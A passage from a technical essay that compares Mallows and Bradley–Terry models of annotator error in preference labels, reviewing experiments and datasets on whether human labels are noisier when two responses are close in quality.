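- **Accumulating evidence.** Paul and colleagues used a drift diffusion model, in which noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold. It builds up faster for distant pairs, which makes answers both quicker and more accurate. In one version they fitted, the average speed is a constant plus a fixed amount for each place of distance. With a fixed threshold and no initial bias, the log-odds of a correct answer then have the form a + b × k, the same as in Mallows' general formula for isolated comparisons.
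- **Neural networks.** *An active neural mechanism for relational learning and fast knowledge reassembly* describes a network trained to learn new lists of eight items. The network showed both a distance effect and an advantage at the ends.

Of these, only the drift diffusion model also explains the response times that Moyer and Landauer measured.

### One ranking for each person

How errors are distributed among participants matters more than the exact curve, but group averages don't show it. If a third of all answers to a pair are wrong, every participant might be wrong on a third of her attempts, or a third of the participants might be wrong every time.

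Liu and colleagues' results were closer to the second possibility. Eight of their 77 participants chose correctly on most attempts at every pair. Of the other 69, 54 got at least one pair wrong on all ten attempts. If each attempt had an independent one-in-three chance of error, someone would get a given pair wrong all ten times with a probability of about one in 59,000. For 64 of the 69, the answers they gave most often to the 28 pairs also formed a single ranking without cycles, although nobody had asked them to rank anything.

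Betasort and Q-learning reproduced the average distance effect in this experiment but not the stable personal errors. In simulations of Q-learning, only 7 of 69 simulated participants got at least one pair wrong 80% of the time or more, compared with 63 of the real participants. Such models add new noise to every choice, so their errors tend to vary from one choice to the next.

Liu and colleagues say that the Mallows model doesn't readily explain their findings either. That is true if the subject draws a new ranking for each question, because her errors would then change from one attempt to the next. But in Crispino and colleagues' version, each person keeps one private ranking. If she always answers according to that ranking, she repeats the same mistakes and her answers contain no cycles, while the group's average accuracy still rises with the distance between items.

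A rough calculation shows that this version is plausible. About 10% of the participants had the whole order right, and a Mallows model with eight items and φ = 0.3 produces the central ranking 9.4% of the time. At that value, accuracy would rise by 3.4 percentage points per place of distance if we weight every distance equally, or 4.5 if we weight every pair equally. The measured rise was about 4. But eight people are too few to estimate φ precisely, and the model fits less well on the one neighbouring pair for which Liu and colleagues give a figure. Participants ordered the third and fourth items correctly 67% of the time, while the model predicts 77%. Liu and colleagues present this pair as an example of a difficult one, so it may not be typical, but we would expect this shortfall if neighbours in the middle of a list are harder to order than those at the ends.

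### How judging responses differs

Participants in Liu and colleagues' experiment judged the same eight pictures 280 times. Remembering one ordered list of the pictures takes less effort than remembering how each of the 28 pairs compares. An annotator who compares two responses to a new prompt has no such list to remember. She has both texts in front of her, so her errors are more likely to come from careless reading or uncertain standards than from poor memory.

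The experimenters also decide the correct order and can remove people who fail to learn it. Graham and Spitzer recruited 150 participants and analysed 83, excluding nearly all the others because their accuracy was too close to chance. Paul and colleagues kept their students in training until they reached 70% accuracy. The remaining participants had therefore learned an order, but with preference labels there may be no correct order to learn.

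The experiments are least informative about near-equal pairs. Any two items in a taught list are at least one place apart, and the experimenter counts one as definitely higher. The experiments therefore can't show whether the error rate approaches 50% as two items become equally good, as the noisy-position model predicts, or stays at the Mallows model's fixed rate for neighbours. To find out, an experimenter would have to vary the gap in quality between two neighbours while keeping their ranks the same.

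## What does the Mallows model predict for preference labels that other models do not?

The Mallows and Bradley–Terry models both predict that error rates fall as the distance between two responses grows, but two other predictions set the Mallows model apart. It limits the error rate for responses ranked next to each other, however similar they are, and it makes the error rate for a pair depend on how many other responses rank between them. The limit is implausible for near-equal pairs and nearly disappears in long lists. The effect of adding responses between a pair is easy to test, but only with annotators who rank several responses at once.

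### Three error curves

The next table compares the Mallows model at φ = 0.5 with two models that have the same error rate for neighbours. The first applies that error rate to every pair, and the second is a Bradley–Terry model whose scores fall in equal steps of 0.69. The last column shows another Bradley–Terry model, with steps of 0.54 chosen to match the Mallows figures as closely as possible overall.

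| Rank distance | Constant error | Mallows, φ = 0.5 | Bradley–Terry, steps of 0.69 | Bradley–Terry, steps of 0.54 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 37% |
| 2 | 33% | 24% | 20% | 25% |
| 3 | 33% | 16% | 11% | 17% |
| 4 | 33% | 11% | 6% | 10% |
| 5 | 33% | 7% | 3% | 6% |

An error rate that falls with distance rules out only the constant model. If the neighbours' error rate is known to be 33%, the Mallows curve lies above the Bradley–Terry curve, by 5 percentage points at distance 3. But a researcher would normally estimate the Bradley–Terry steps from all the labels together, which would give something like the last column. The error rates in that column are within 2 points of the Mallows rates except for neighbours, where they are 3.5 points higher.

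The log-odds of a correct label explain why. Under the Mallows model they are 0.69, 1.16, 1.64, 2.14 and 2.65 at distances 1 to 5, so each extra place adds about 0.5. That is nearly a straight line, as in the Bradley–Terry model. But the Bradley–Terry line must pass through zero at distance zero, because equal scores mean even odds, whereas the Mallows line, extended to distance zero, would be at about 0.2. The two models therefore differ most for the closest pairs.

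### The ceiling on error for neighbours

The central ranking in a Mallows model allows no ties, so two responses are always at least one place apart. The model's error rate for a pair can therefore never exceed φ/(1 + φ).

As the score difference between two neighbouring responses shrinks from 1 to 0.1 to 0.01, the Bradley–Terry error rate rises from 26.9% to 47.5% to 49.8%, while the Mallows error rate at φ = 0.5 stays at 33.3%. If the second response were a copy of the first with one comma moved, the Mallows model would still predict that annotators choose the better version two times out of three. No one could do that reliably, so the model must fail as the quality gap approaches zero. Experiments could establish how small the gap has to be before it fails.

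Raising φ doesn't solve this. An error rate of 47.5% for neighbours requires φ = 0.905. In a ranking of nine responses, annotators would then put the worst ahead of the best 36% of the time, and the error rate would fall below 5% only for responses at least 42 places apart. A set of nine might easily contain two near-copies and one gibberish response. The Mallows model uses the same φ for every pair, while a Bradley–Terry model can give the near-copies almost the same score and the gibberish a much lower one.

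### What happens when other responses come between

The Mallows model also predicts that adding other responses to a ranking can change the error rate for a pair. If three new responses rank between two neighbours, the distance between the neighbours rises from 1 to 4, and at φ = 0.5 their predicted error rate falls from 33% to 11%. In the Bradley–Terry model it stays at 33%, because the new responses don't change the difference between the neighbours' scores.

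The Mallows prediction can be strange when applied to Chatbot Arena, a website where users see answers from two language models and vote for the better one or declare a tie. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), the site turns the votes into Bradley–Terry scores and ranks the language models by them. Suppose one language model wins two thirds of its contests with the model ranked just below it, and then three new models enter the leaderboard between them. If the Mallows formula applied to leaderboard positions, the lower model would lose about two thirds of its wins against the higher one, even though both would give the same answers as before and the voters comparing them might never have heard of the new models.

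Rank distance makes more sense if the list being ranked is the thousand responses that a language model would be most likely to write to a prompt, in order of quality. If 300 of them rank between two responses, those two probably differ a good deal, and if none do, the two are probably close. Rank distance then measures the quality gap in percentiles. This only works if the length of the list is fixed and the value of φ suits a list of a thousand. It also exaggerates the distance between responses wherever the language model writes many similar ones.

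### Long lists and the normalised model

Boehmer and colleagues propose a normalised Mallows model for comparing lists of different lengths. They fix norm-φ instead of φ. Norm-φ is the expected number of reversed pairs divided by the number expected in a completely random ranking. They then solve numerically for the φ that gives this value at each list length. With norm-φ fixed, φ approaches 1 as the list grows, and 1 − φ is roughly a constant divided by the number of items.

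They distinguish the models by what happens when an item is added. In the original model, the new item joins at the bottom of the central ranking and leaves the others as they were. In the normalised model, the new item is more like one of random quality, and adding it moves all the others closer together. They think the original model might suit a list of the best smartphones, where each addition is probably worse than those already on it.

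Their evidence for the normalised model is that disagreement stayed about level as the football, Spotify and Tour de France rankings grew longer. The football lists varied widely in length because some outlets rank only the top division of college teams and others rank two. The finding isn't evidence for either error curve, because they measured total disagreement against list length, not the error rate at each distance.

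The normalised model makes a very different prediction for near-equal pairs. Suppose φ is 0.5 in rankings of nine responses, so that a ranking reverses 17% of the pairs on average. The next table keeps that share fixed as the list gets longer.

| Responses in the list | φ | Error rate for neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.50 | 33.3% |
| 100 | 0.91 | 47.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 49.8% |

With a thousand responses, the ceiling is so close to 50% that it no longer matters. The rest of the curve is also nearly the same as the Bradley–Terry model's. At 100, 200 and 400 places apart, the Mallows error rates are 34.7%, 21.8% and 6.7%, while a Bradley–Terry model with equal steps of 0.0063 gives 34.8%, 22.1% and 7.5%. In principle, enough labels could distinguish the two models, but any small departure from equal steps would hide the difference.

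So the prediction for near-equal pairs depends on how many possible responses the ranking includes, and for most preference labels nobody has listed them. The ceiling is 33% if we assume nine possible responses, and there is practically no ceiling if we assume a thousand.

### Learning the distance function

The curve also depends on how the model measures the distance between two rankings. Kendall tau, which counts reversed pairs, is only the usual choice. Alimohammadi and Asgari (2025), in *Mallows Model with Learned Distance Metrics*, estimate the measure from the data. They take the number of places each item has moved, raise it to a power α, and add up the results:

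distance = Σ |places moved|^α

This is Spearman distance when α = 2 and the total number of places moved when α = 1. As α approaches zero, it becomes a count of the items that are out of place, because any positive number to the power of zero is 1. A larger α makes long moves rarer relative to short ones.

Three items are enough to show the effect on error rates. If each version has an error rate of 33.3% for neighbours, the rates for the two outer items are:

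| Model | Error rate for the outer pair |
|---|---|
| α close to 0 | 27.2% |
| Kendall tau | 23.8% |
| α = 1 | 23.2% |
| Bradley–Terry, equal steps | 20.0% |
| α = 2 | 18.9% |

A Mallows model with a free α can therefore predict a value above, below or equal to the Bradley–Terry figure. This flexibility makes it more useful for prediction, but it also means that the shape of the curve is not evidence for or against the Mallows family as a whole.

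Alimohammadi and Asgari fitted the model to rankings of ten items each. The estimated α was 0.44 for college football teams and 1.10 for college basketball teams, so large upsets in the rankings were relatively more common in football. It was 0.76 for 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, the dataset most like preference labels, but this estimate varied widely between repeated fits (standard deviation 0.38). When they fitted the model to rankings of 100 teams in either sport, α dropped almost to zero. We wouldn't expect α to depend so heavily on the number of teams ranked if it described something stable about how experts judge teams.

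On rankings not used for fitting, the version with a learned α ordered 59.9% of basketball pairs correctly, compared with 56.4% for the Kendall version. For sushi, the figures were 51.6% and 51.1%, both barely better than guessing. A third model, Plackett–Luce, ordered 49.5% of basketball pairs and 48.2% of sushi pairs correctly.

The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to whole rankings. Marden explains it with a vase of coloured balls, in which each item has its own colour and a share of the balls equal to its strength. The colour of the first ball drawn takes first place, the next new colour drawn takes second, and so on. The chance that one item finishes ahead of another is exactly the Bradley–Terry probability. Plackett–Luce's poor results here would therefore count against Bradley–Terry if they were reliable, but a model with ten strengths should not do worse than guessing after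 training on 4,000 sushi rankings. Alimohammadi and Asgari suggest that overfitting explains the basketball result. With so few parameters and so many rankings, a problem with the fitting procedure or the scoring seems at least as likely.

### Ranking tasks and isolated comparisons

OpenAI's contractors for InstructGPT ranked four to nine responses at a time. For such labels, the Mallows model directly predicts that error rates are lower for pairs farther apart in the ranking, by an amount that φ determines. Chatbot Arena's voters, like most annotators, compare only two answers. In the simplest construction of the Mallows model, error rates fall with distance because cyclic sets of comparisons are discarded, so the model predicts the same error rate for every pair compared in isolation. Under that construction, a dataset with two responses per prompt would refute the model if close pairs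 were noisier than distant ones.

Crispino and colleagues avoid this by assuming that each person answers from a private ranking, which she sometimes misreports. The misreporting rate is the same for every pair in the constant version of their model. In the similarity-dependent version, it falls with the distance d between the two items in her own ranking of n items:

log-odds of a mistake = −β₀ − β₁ × (d − 1) / (n − 2)

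β₀ sets the mistake rate for neighbours and β₁ sets how quickly it falls. With ten items, β₀ = 1.1 and β₁ = 5, she would misreport 25% of neighbouring pairs, 9% of pairs three places apart and 3% of pairs five places apart. Crispino and colleagues require β₀ to be positive, which keeps the mistake rate for neighbours below 50%. So this version has a ceiling too.

This work does not show which version describes people better. Crispino and colleagues fitted only the constant version to the answers from their experiment with 12 sounds, although 37 of the 46 listeners contradicted themselves. They compared the two versions on simulated listeners whose mistakes did become rarer with distance, and checked whether the three sounds that the model placed highest for a listener were all in that listener's true top five. They were for 88–94% of listeners with the similarity-dependent version, depending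 on the settings, and for 85–92% with the constant version. Crispino and colleagues attribute the small difference to the strong constraint of fitting each person's answers to a single ranking, which makes the exact form of the mistakes hardly matter. Either version can therefore be used to recover the rankings, but such data contain little information about whether close pairs cause more mistakes.

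It would be more informative to ask the same person about the same pair twice, which the sound experiment did not do. If she has a 10% chance of misreporting any pair, she will give the same answer twice 82% of the time, however similar the sounds are. With the similarity-dependent rates above, she would give the same answer twice for 62.5% of neighbouring pairs and 95% of pairs five places apart.

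The listeners also did not share a common ranking of the sounds. Crispino and colleagues sorted the listeners into three groups, each with its own central ranking. The sound that kept the fullest range of pitch, volume and movement came first in one group's ranking and last in another's. A model with a single central ranking would have treated some of these preferences as errors.

One could instead give each person private scores and let her choose by the Bradley–Terry formula. Crispino and colleagues tried this and report that it performed poorly when each person judged few pairs and none of them twice. Part of the reason is that Bradley–Terry scores have no finite best estimate if the items can be split into two groups where no item in the second ever beat an item in the first. This happens often when each person makes few comparisons. Preference annotators also judge few pairs from any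 one set of responses, so private rankings may be more practical for them. But being easier to estimate from little data doesn't make private rankings a more accurate description of how people judge.

### Do the odds multiply?

One test compares preferences among three responses, A, B and C, and needs neither quality scores nor a known ranking. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if annotators prefer A to B by 2 to 1 and B to C by 2 to 1, they must prefer A to C by 4 to 1, or 80% of the time, because the log-odds for the first two pairs add up to the log-odds for the third. Under the Mallows model at φ = 0.5, the odds for A over C are only 3.2 to 1, or 76.2%. If all pairs had the same error rate, the odds for A over C would be 2 to 1.

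If the odds are 1.5 to 1 that A beats B and 9 to 1 that B beats C, the Bradley–Terry model multiplies them to get 13.5 to 1 that A beats C, whatever the three responses are about. The same property lets Chatbot Arena estimate how two language models would compare even if no user has seen them together. *The Leaderboard Illusion* notes that a chain of other contests has to connect the two models.

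*Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (Makur and Singh, 2024) turns this idea into a formal test that measures how far a whole table of comparisons is from the nearest Bradley–Terry model. If there are n items and each pair has k comparisons, the smallest departure that any test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nk). A large set of items can therefore make up for having few comparisons of each pair, but the items must come from one connected set. When a prompt has only two responses, some Bradley–Terry model fits the comparisons perfectly whatever the annotators choose.

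A dataset could fail this test for reasons unrelated to the Mallows model. Makur and Singh give the example of home advantage in sport, which a plain Bradley–Terry model can't represent. Annotators who favour whichever response they read first would cause the same problem.

Mixing different annotators can be just as misleading. Suppose half of them choose correctly on 80% of neighbouring pairs and the other half on 53.3%, and each half follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Together they are right on 66.7% of neighbouring pairs. For A and C, the first half are right 94.1% of the time and the second half 56.6%, which averages to 75.4%. That is even lower than the Mallows prediction of 76.2%, although no annotator follows the Mallows model. Researchers would have to run the test separately for annotators of similar accuracy, which takes many more labels.

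Passing the test would be informative about Mallows but wouldn't confirm Bradley–Terry specifically, because the model with noisy positions on a mental line predicts 80.5% for A over C and Bradley–Terry predicts 80%. Marden conjectures that all reasonable models of this type give nearly the same choice probabilities, so most experiments could not distinguish them.

### Does adding responses change the error rate?

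In the other test, three groups of annotators rank responses. The first group ranks only A and B. The second also ranks a response C that is between A and B in quality. For the third group, C is worse than both. The researchers look only at whether each annotator ranked A above B.

The next table assumes that the first group's error rate is 33.3%. In the models that use scores, C's score is either midway between A's and B's or as far below B's as B's is below A's.

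| Model | C between A and B | C below both |
|---|---|---|
| Mallows, φ = 0.5 | 23.8% | 33.3% |
| Plackett–Luce | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Bradley–Terry, cycles discarded | 28.4% | 29.7% |

Of these models, only the Mallows model predicts that the error rate falls when C comes between the other two and stays the same when it doesn't. If annotators judge each response separately and then sort the responses by those judgments, the error rate should not change in either case, as in the Plackett–Luce model. If they compare the responses in pairs and work to remove contradictions, it should fall in both cases.

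The group with C below both is also a control. Reading a third response might raise the error rate wherever C ranks, because it takes time and attention, or lower it by giving annotators a better idea of what the prompt requires. Either effect would appear in both groups that see C, so a difference between those two groups is the better evidence.

The test needs far fewer annotators when more responses lie between A and B. With one response between them, the Mallows model predicts that the error rate falls from 33.3% to 23.8%. About 350 annotators in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting that fall if the model is right, and a 5% chance of a false positive if there is no difference. With three responses between them, the predicted error rate is 10.5%, and about 50 annotators in each group would be enough. An experiment of that size could rule out the Mallows model's most unusual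 prediction, at least for one set of responses.

### How many labels it takes to compare the curves

Comparing the error curves directly is harder. At distance 3, the Bradley–Terry model with steps of 0.69 predicts an error rate of p₀ = 11.1%, and the Mallows model predicts p₁ = 16.2%. For 80% power at the 5% level, the number of labels is

n = (1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₁ − p₀)²

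The two terms in the numerator are 0.616 and 0.310, and the error rates differ by 0.051, which gives about 330 labels. If the researcher instead tests whether the data contradict the Mallows model, the figure is about 380.

That calculation assumes that neighbours have an error rate of exactly 33.3%. If the researcher can choose the Bradley–Terry steps freely, steps of 0.54 give an error rate of 16.5% at distance 3, and no realistic number of labels would separate that from the Mallows prediction of 16.2%. Neighbours are a better test, because Bradley–Terry with those steps predicts 36.8% and Mallows predicts 33.3%. Telling those apart takes about 1,500 labels, even if the researcher already knows the steps.

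Checking whether the odds multiply doesn't require knowing the steps, but it also takes many labels, because the uncertainty in every pair adds to the total. With A, B and C, it takes about 2,300 labels for each of the three pairs. A longer chain needs fewer labels in total. If annotators compare A with B, B with C, C with D, and A with D, about 860 labels for each of the four pairs are enough.

All these figures depend on the labels being independent. A ranking of nine responses contains six pairs at distance 3, but an annotator who misjudges one response may get several of those pairs wrong. It is safest to take one pair from each ranking, which means 330 rankings for 330 labels.

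The error curves also require knowing the correct order, which determines which pairs are at distance 3 and which labels are errors. Researchers could use the majority's order as the central ranking, but at φ = 0.5, about 50 people would have to rank the same nine responses to give a 95% chance that the majority is right about all eight neighbouring pairs. If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, near-equal responses would require far more people, since its error rate for them is close to 50%. Discarding the pairs whose majority order remained uncertain would remove those on which the two models disagree most.

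## Are human labels noisier when two responses are close in quality?

In most datasets, annotators agree more often when one response is much better than the other, as both the Mallows and Bradley–Terry models predict. This evidence is weaker than it looks because researchers often use the same votes to estimate both how close two responses are and how noisy the labels are, which would make even a constant error rate seem to rise for close pairs. Studies that measure the gap in other ways mostly find the same effect, but they don't precisely estimate the error rate for near-equal pairs, where the two models differ most.

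### When the votes define the gap

Suppose four annotators label every pair, and each of them contradicts the true order 25% of the time, however far apart the responses are. There are six ways to choose the two annotators who are wrong, so the chance of a 2–2 split is

6 × 0.25² × 0.75² = 0.21

All four agree on 32% of pairs, nearly always because they are all right. A researcher who assumed that unanimous pairs were far apart and evenly split pairs were near-equal would get these results:

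| Votes | Share of pairs | Agreement between two of the four annotators | Chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–0 | 32% | 100% | 1% |
| 3–1 | 47% | 50% | 10% |
| 2–2 | 21% | 33% | No majority |

Every pair is equally hard, but agreement seems to fall steeply as the responses get closer. Two new annotators would agree 62.5% of the time in every row. Researchers can therefore avoid this false trend by using some annotators' votes to group the pairs and other annotators' votes to measure the noise.

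Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied agreement in a dataset of 64,832 human judgements on pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. Annotators split 11 to 11 on one pair, while all 22 preferred the same summary on another. Gooding and Mansoor argue that agreement depends heavily on the difference in quality, but they infer that difference from the votes.

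They built four training sets of 2,000 pairs each, with the highest agreement, the lowest agreement, a spread of agreement levels, and a random selection. They trained a reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 other pairs. The spread gave the most accurate reward model, and the lowest-agreement set gave the least accurate one. Its scores also had almost no correlation with experts' ratings of how relevant summaries were (0.09, compared with 0.74 for the spread). We would expect this if the labels on the lowest-agreement pairs were close to random. But annotators might also split evenly because half of them want more detail, and the votes would look the same as if the summaries were equally good.

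Chance is a poor explanation for an even split, though, when a pair has many votes. Labellers in this dataset agreed 72% of the time, which corresponds to an error rate of about 17% if they erred equally often on every pair. At that rate, 22 votes would split 11–11 on only one pair in 3,500. The dataset has enough judgements to give 22 votes to at most 2,946 pairs, and most comparisons went to a single labeller. So some pairs are almost certainly harder than others. The two summaries in the 11–11 pair are nearly the same in content, since both are about whether a road trip should revisit childhood places or go somewhere new.

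Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, use agreement among annotators as a sign of how strong a preference is, and report that this helps reward models learn from less data. This doesn't show that agreement tracks the quality gap. In the table above, unanimous labels are far more reliable than 3–1 majorities even though every gap is the same, so giving them more weight could help anyway. Kaufmann and colleagues also consider response times, since people often answer faster when they have a strong preference. Response times would measure the gap separately from the votes, as they did for digits in Moyer and Landauer's work. But annotators differ in speed and some texts take longer to read, so Kaufmann and colleagues recommend comparing times only within similar groups, such as the answers of one annotator. Their tests of this signal used simulated response times.

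### Annotators' ratings of their own preferences

Many labelling forms ask how much better the chosen response is. Meta collected such ratings for Llama 2, a language model it released in 2023. Annotators wrote a prompt, saw responses from two variants of the model, and had to choose one. They then rated their choice as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better/unsure". *Llama 2* (2023) gives the accuracy of two reward models on labels that Meta had kept out of training, each tested on its own kind of data:

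| Annotator's rating | Helpfulness reward model | Safety reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better/unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |

Accuracy here is the share of labels for which the reward model gave the chosen response the higher score. A mismatch can mean that the annotator was wrong or that the reward model was. If the reward model is right about the true order with probability m, the annotator's error rate is ε, and their errors are independent, then

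accuracy = m(1 − ε) + (1 − m)ε

The 54.7% in the last row could come from a perfect reward model and annotators who err on 45.3% of pairs, a reward model that is right 64% of the time and annotators who err on 33.3%, or a reward model that is right 54.7% of the time and annotators who never err. If the reward model does better than chance, the annotators' average error rate is therefore at most 45.3%, but it could be zero. Meta also trained the reward model to score responses further apart when annotators strongly preferred one, which may have raised its accuracy on those pairs.

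Meta also reports that annotators agreed with each other more on distinct responses, which is more direct evidence about human noise. But strength ratings have a further problem when the same person chooses the response and rates the gap. If her impression of a pair varies from day to day, a weak impression is more likely to be wrong, even if all pairs are equally far apart in quality.

The small repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, in which ten participants judged the same pairs twice, shows how much this could matter. Suppose every pair had the same true quality gap. Each participant's impression of the gap is normally distributed, and she prefers the worse response 20% of the time. She says "slightly better" when her impression is weak, and we set the threshold so that this happens for 39% of pairs, as in the test.

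| First answer | Same side on repeat, actual test | Same side on repeat, all gaps equal |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 58.6% | 58.4% |
| Much better | 73.9% | 74.1% |

A test of 75 comparisons is too small for such a close match to mean much, and many other assumptions would fit as well. But the match means the test isn't evidence that close pairs are noisier, even if the difference between its two groups is real. For each participant, the researchers also used a language model to pick the 15 of 100 pairs with the most substantial differences, so the test probably included few near-equal pairs. A new test could avoid the first problem by having one annotator rate the gap and two others supply the labels. In the example with equal gaps, those two would agree 68% of the time in both groups.

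Newer datasets have several annotators per pair, so they could in principle show whether labels are noisier for close pairs, but cleaning can remove the evidence. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) collected preferences on 40,476 pairs, with at least three annotators per pair. Annotators chose one of six ratings, from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero. For each pair, Wang and colleagues kept the three ratings that agreed most, and they dropped the pair if those three still differed by more than 2 points.

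Opposite ratings survive this filter only if they are −1 and +1, the two "slightly better" options. If one annotator gives −2 and another gives +1, the ratings are 3 points apart, so the filter removes either one of them or the whole response pair. In the cleaned data, annotators therefore never contradict each other about a strong preference, even if they did originally. The reported agreement is very high (a weighted kappa of 0.890, where 1 is perfect), but it is calculated on the cleaned data and penalises large differences much more than small ones, so it is a poor measure of agreement on near-equal pairs.

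The meaning of "slightly better" also varies across the dataset. One company's annotators gave the English and coding pairs ratings that clustered around −2 and +2, while another company's annotators gave the multilingual pairs ratings that clustered around 0. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first company may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgements, or that the multilingual prompts were easier, leaving less difference between responses.

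Datasets that exclude ties are also likely to understate error rates for near-equal pairs, because the closest pairs are the most likely to be dropped. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people judged 120 pairs of answers and could call a tie. The researchers excluded one person who agreed less with the rest. Among the other five, 63% of disagreements were between someone who called a tie and someone who chose an answer. A study that counts only opposite choices as disagreement would miss these cases, while a form without a tie option would turn some of them into contradictory labels.

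### Responses from different systems

Researchers can also choose pairs by where the responses came from. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), the source of the data that Gooding and Mansoor later used, compared summaries of Reddit posts this way. The researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same trained model, with settings that made its output vary, and about 80% of the time when one came from a weaker model and the other was the human-written reference. These figures exclude comparisons in which either person had no preference.

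The pairs were grouped by the source of their summaries rather than by the votes, so chance splits in the votes can't explain the difference between the groups. If the researchers' errors were independent, their error rates would be about 23% for summaries from the same model and 11% for the easier pairs. Some of the summaries from one model must have been much better than others, so the 23% is an average. A constant error rate of 23% would fit the data, but so would a Bradley–Terry model in which the score differences between summaries have a standard deviation of about 1.5. Under that model, the two summaries would score within 1 point of each other in half of the pairs, and the closest pairs would have error rates near 50%.

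The researchers' agreement rose to about 95% in cases they had discussed. This suggests that many of their disagreements came from oversights or different readings of the task that discussion could resolve, although some of the rise may come from people giving way to each other.

Comparisons of chatbots show the effect over a wider range of quality. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* compared answers from six language models, from GPT-4 down to the much weaker LLaMA-13B, and measured how often GPT-4 as a judge agreed with human judges. Excluding ties, GPT-4 and the humans agreed on about 70% of votes when the two models had similar win rates. Agreement rose to nearly 100% as the difference in win rates grew.

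Win rates also come from votes, but this is less of a problem when each rate combines votes on many questions. If GPT-4 and the humans had constant error rates, they would agree equally often for every pair of models, regardless of how often one model's answer was truly better. The rise in agreement is therefore good evidence against constant error rates. It doesn't show how much of the extra noise was human, since GPT-4 was one of the two judges in every comparison.

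*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) measured agreement between human experts directly. Five people with graduate degrees, most of them in computer science, ranked sets of three research reports written by AI systems, taking 45 to 50 minutes per set. The experts agreed 55.3% of the time when comparing the two highest-ranked systems and 73.1% of the time when comparing the best and worst. These labels suit the Mallows model better than most because they come from rankings.

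The difference is in the expected direction, but it could be due to chance. If the comparisons were spread evenly over the possible pairings of six systems, each pairing had about 40 comparisons. The 18-point difference would then have a margin of error of about 21 points. Agreement over all six systems was 55.0%, no higher than for the closest two. The experts could also declare ties, and it counted as a disagreement when one expert declared a tie and the other chose a response. The researchers say that giving half credit in these cases would raise agreement from 55.0% to 82.9%, but that can't be right, because half credit for every disagreement would raise it only to 77.5%.

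*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) found that closeness in quality had no effect on label noise in MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between responses from six language models. Two crowd workers and two screened experts labelled each pair. Jha sorted the pairs into three groups by the quality gap between the two models that produced the responses. The crowd workers' majority label differed from the experts' on 48.1% of pairs from the most closely matched models, 50.3% in the middle group, and 51.4% from the most widely separated models.

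Tie-breaking could have hidden an effect here. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of pairs, which left no majority, so an arbitrary rule decided about half of the expert labels. Jha tried several rules, and the average of the three groups (49.9%) matches only the result for a rule that he calls hypothetical. The models were also fairly close in quality, with the best and worst about 20 percentage points apart in average win rate, while MT-Bench included pairs of models where one almost always won.

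The average quality gap between two models is also a crude measure of the gap between two of their responses. Two equally good models may each win half of the prompts by a wide margin, and a weak model may match a strong one on an easy question. Grouping pairs by model therefore puts both close and distant pairs in every group, which makes any effect of distance look smaller. Differences in taste can also make the effect look smaller, and Zhang and colleagues attributed most disagreements in MultiPref to such differences.

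### Gaps measured without the annotators

Automated scores can measure the quality gap for each pair of responses separately. *ReFigBench* (2026) tests how well AI systems rebuild scientific figures as editable PowerPoint slides. An automated judge scored each attempt, and human annotators compared pairs of attempts. Of 4,270 human judgements, 2,990 favoured one side, and the automated judge agreed with 72.4% of those. Agreement was about 50% when the judge's two scores were less than 2 points apart and rose to 87.0% when they were more than 10 points apart.

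This study avoids the circularity because it measures the gap without using the human votes. But it can't give the human error rate for the closest pairs, because the automated judge may be guessing when two scores are almost the same. If the judge is right half the time, the accuracy formula gives 50% agreement whether humans err on 10% of pairs or on 50%. For large gaps, agreement was 87.0%, which means that annotators were wrong at most 13% of the time if their errors were independent of the judge's.

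*MMGenBench* (2024) found a similar pattern for image captions. An automated score agreed with the majority of nine annotators on 72.4% of the 76 pairs with the closest scores, and on 94.3% of the 665 pairs with the largest differences. Taking the majority of nine labels hides much of the noise in individual labels. If each annotator were wrong a third of the time, the majority would still be right on 86% of pairs.

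An experimenter who plants an error in one response knows which is worse without needing a score. Wang and colleagues report that RM-Bench, a test for reward models, uses this method for ordinary chat. It pairs responses from one strong language model with copies that contain inserted errors, sometimes made by changing a single word. People verified that the originals were correct and the copies were not. The same pairs could be used to test annotators who haven't been told which response is correct.

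Such pairs are close in wording but not necessarily in quality. If the changed word turns a safe dose into a dangerous one, the two responses differ greatly in quality, but an annotator who skims them may choose at random. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes such mistakes on the website of the same name. Experts agreed with each other 79.4% and 89.8% of the time in two sets of comparisons, while ordinary users agreed with experts between 72% and 83% of the time. The researchers attribute most of the shortfall to users who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. Annotators can therefore often mislabel a pair with a large quality gap if the gap is hard to see.

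A response's length can matter as much as whether it contains an error. One of the reward models that Wang and colleagues trained on human labels picked the correct response in 84.6% of RM-Bench pairs when both responses were concise, but in only 59.8% when the wrong response was longer. The gap in correctness can't explain this drop under either the Mallows model or the Bradley–Terry model. The reward model may have learned to favour length from the annotators, though its accuracy doesn't show how often they would make the same mistake.

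### How noisy are the closest pairs?

Some of these figures are compatible with the Mallows model's maximum error rate of 33.3% at φ = 0.5. Stiennon and colleagues' average for summaries from the same model was about 23%, and the limit from Llama 2's "negligibly better" pairs is 45.3%. But both are averages over pairs with different gaps, so the error rate for the closest pairs could be higher.

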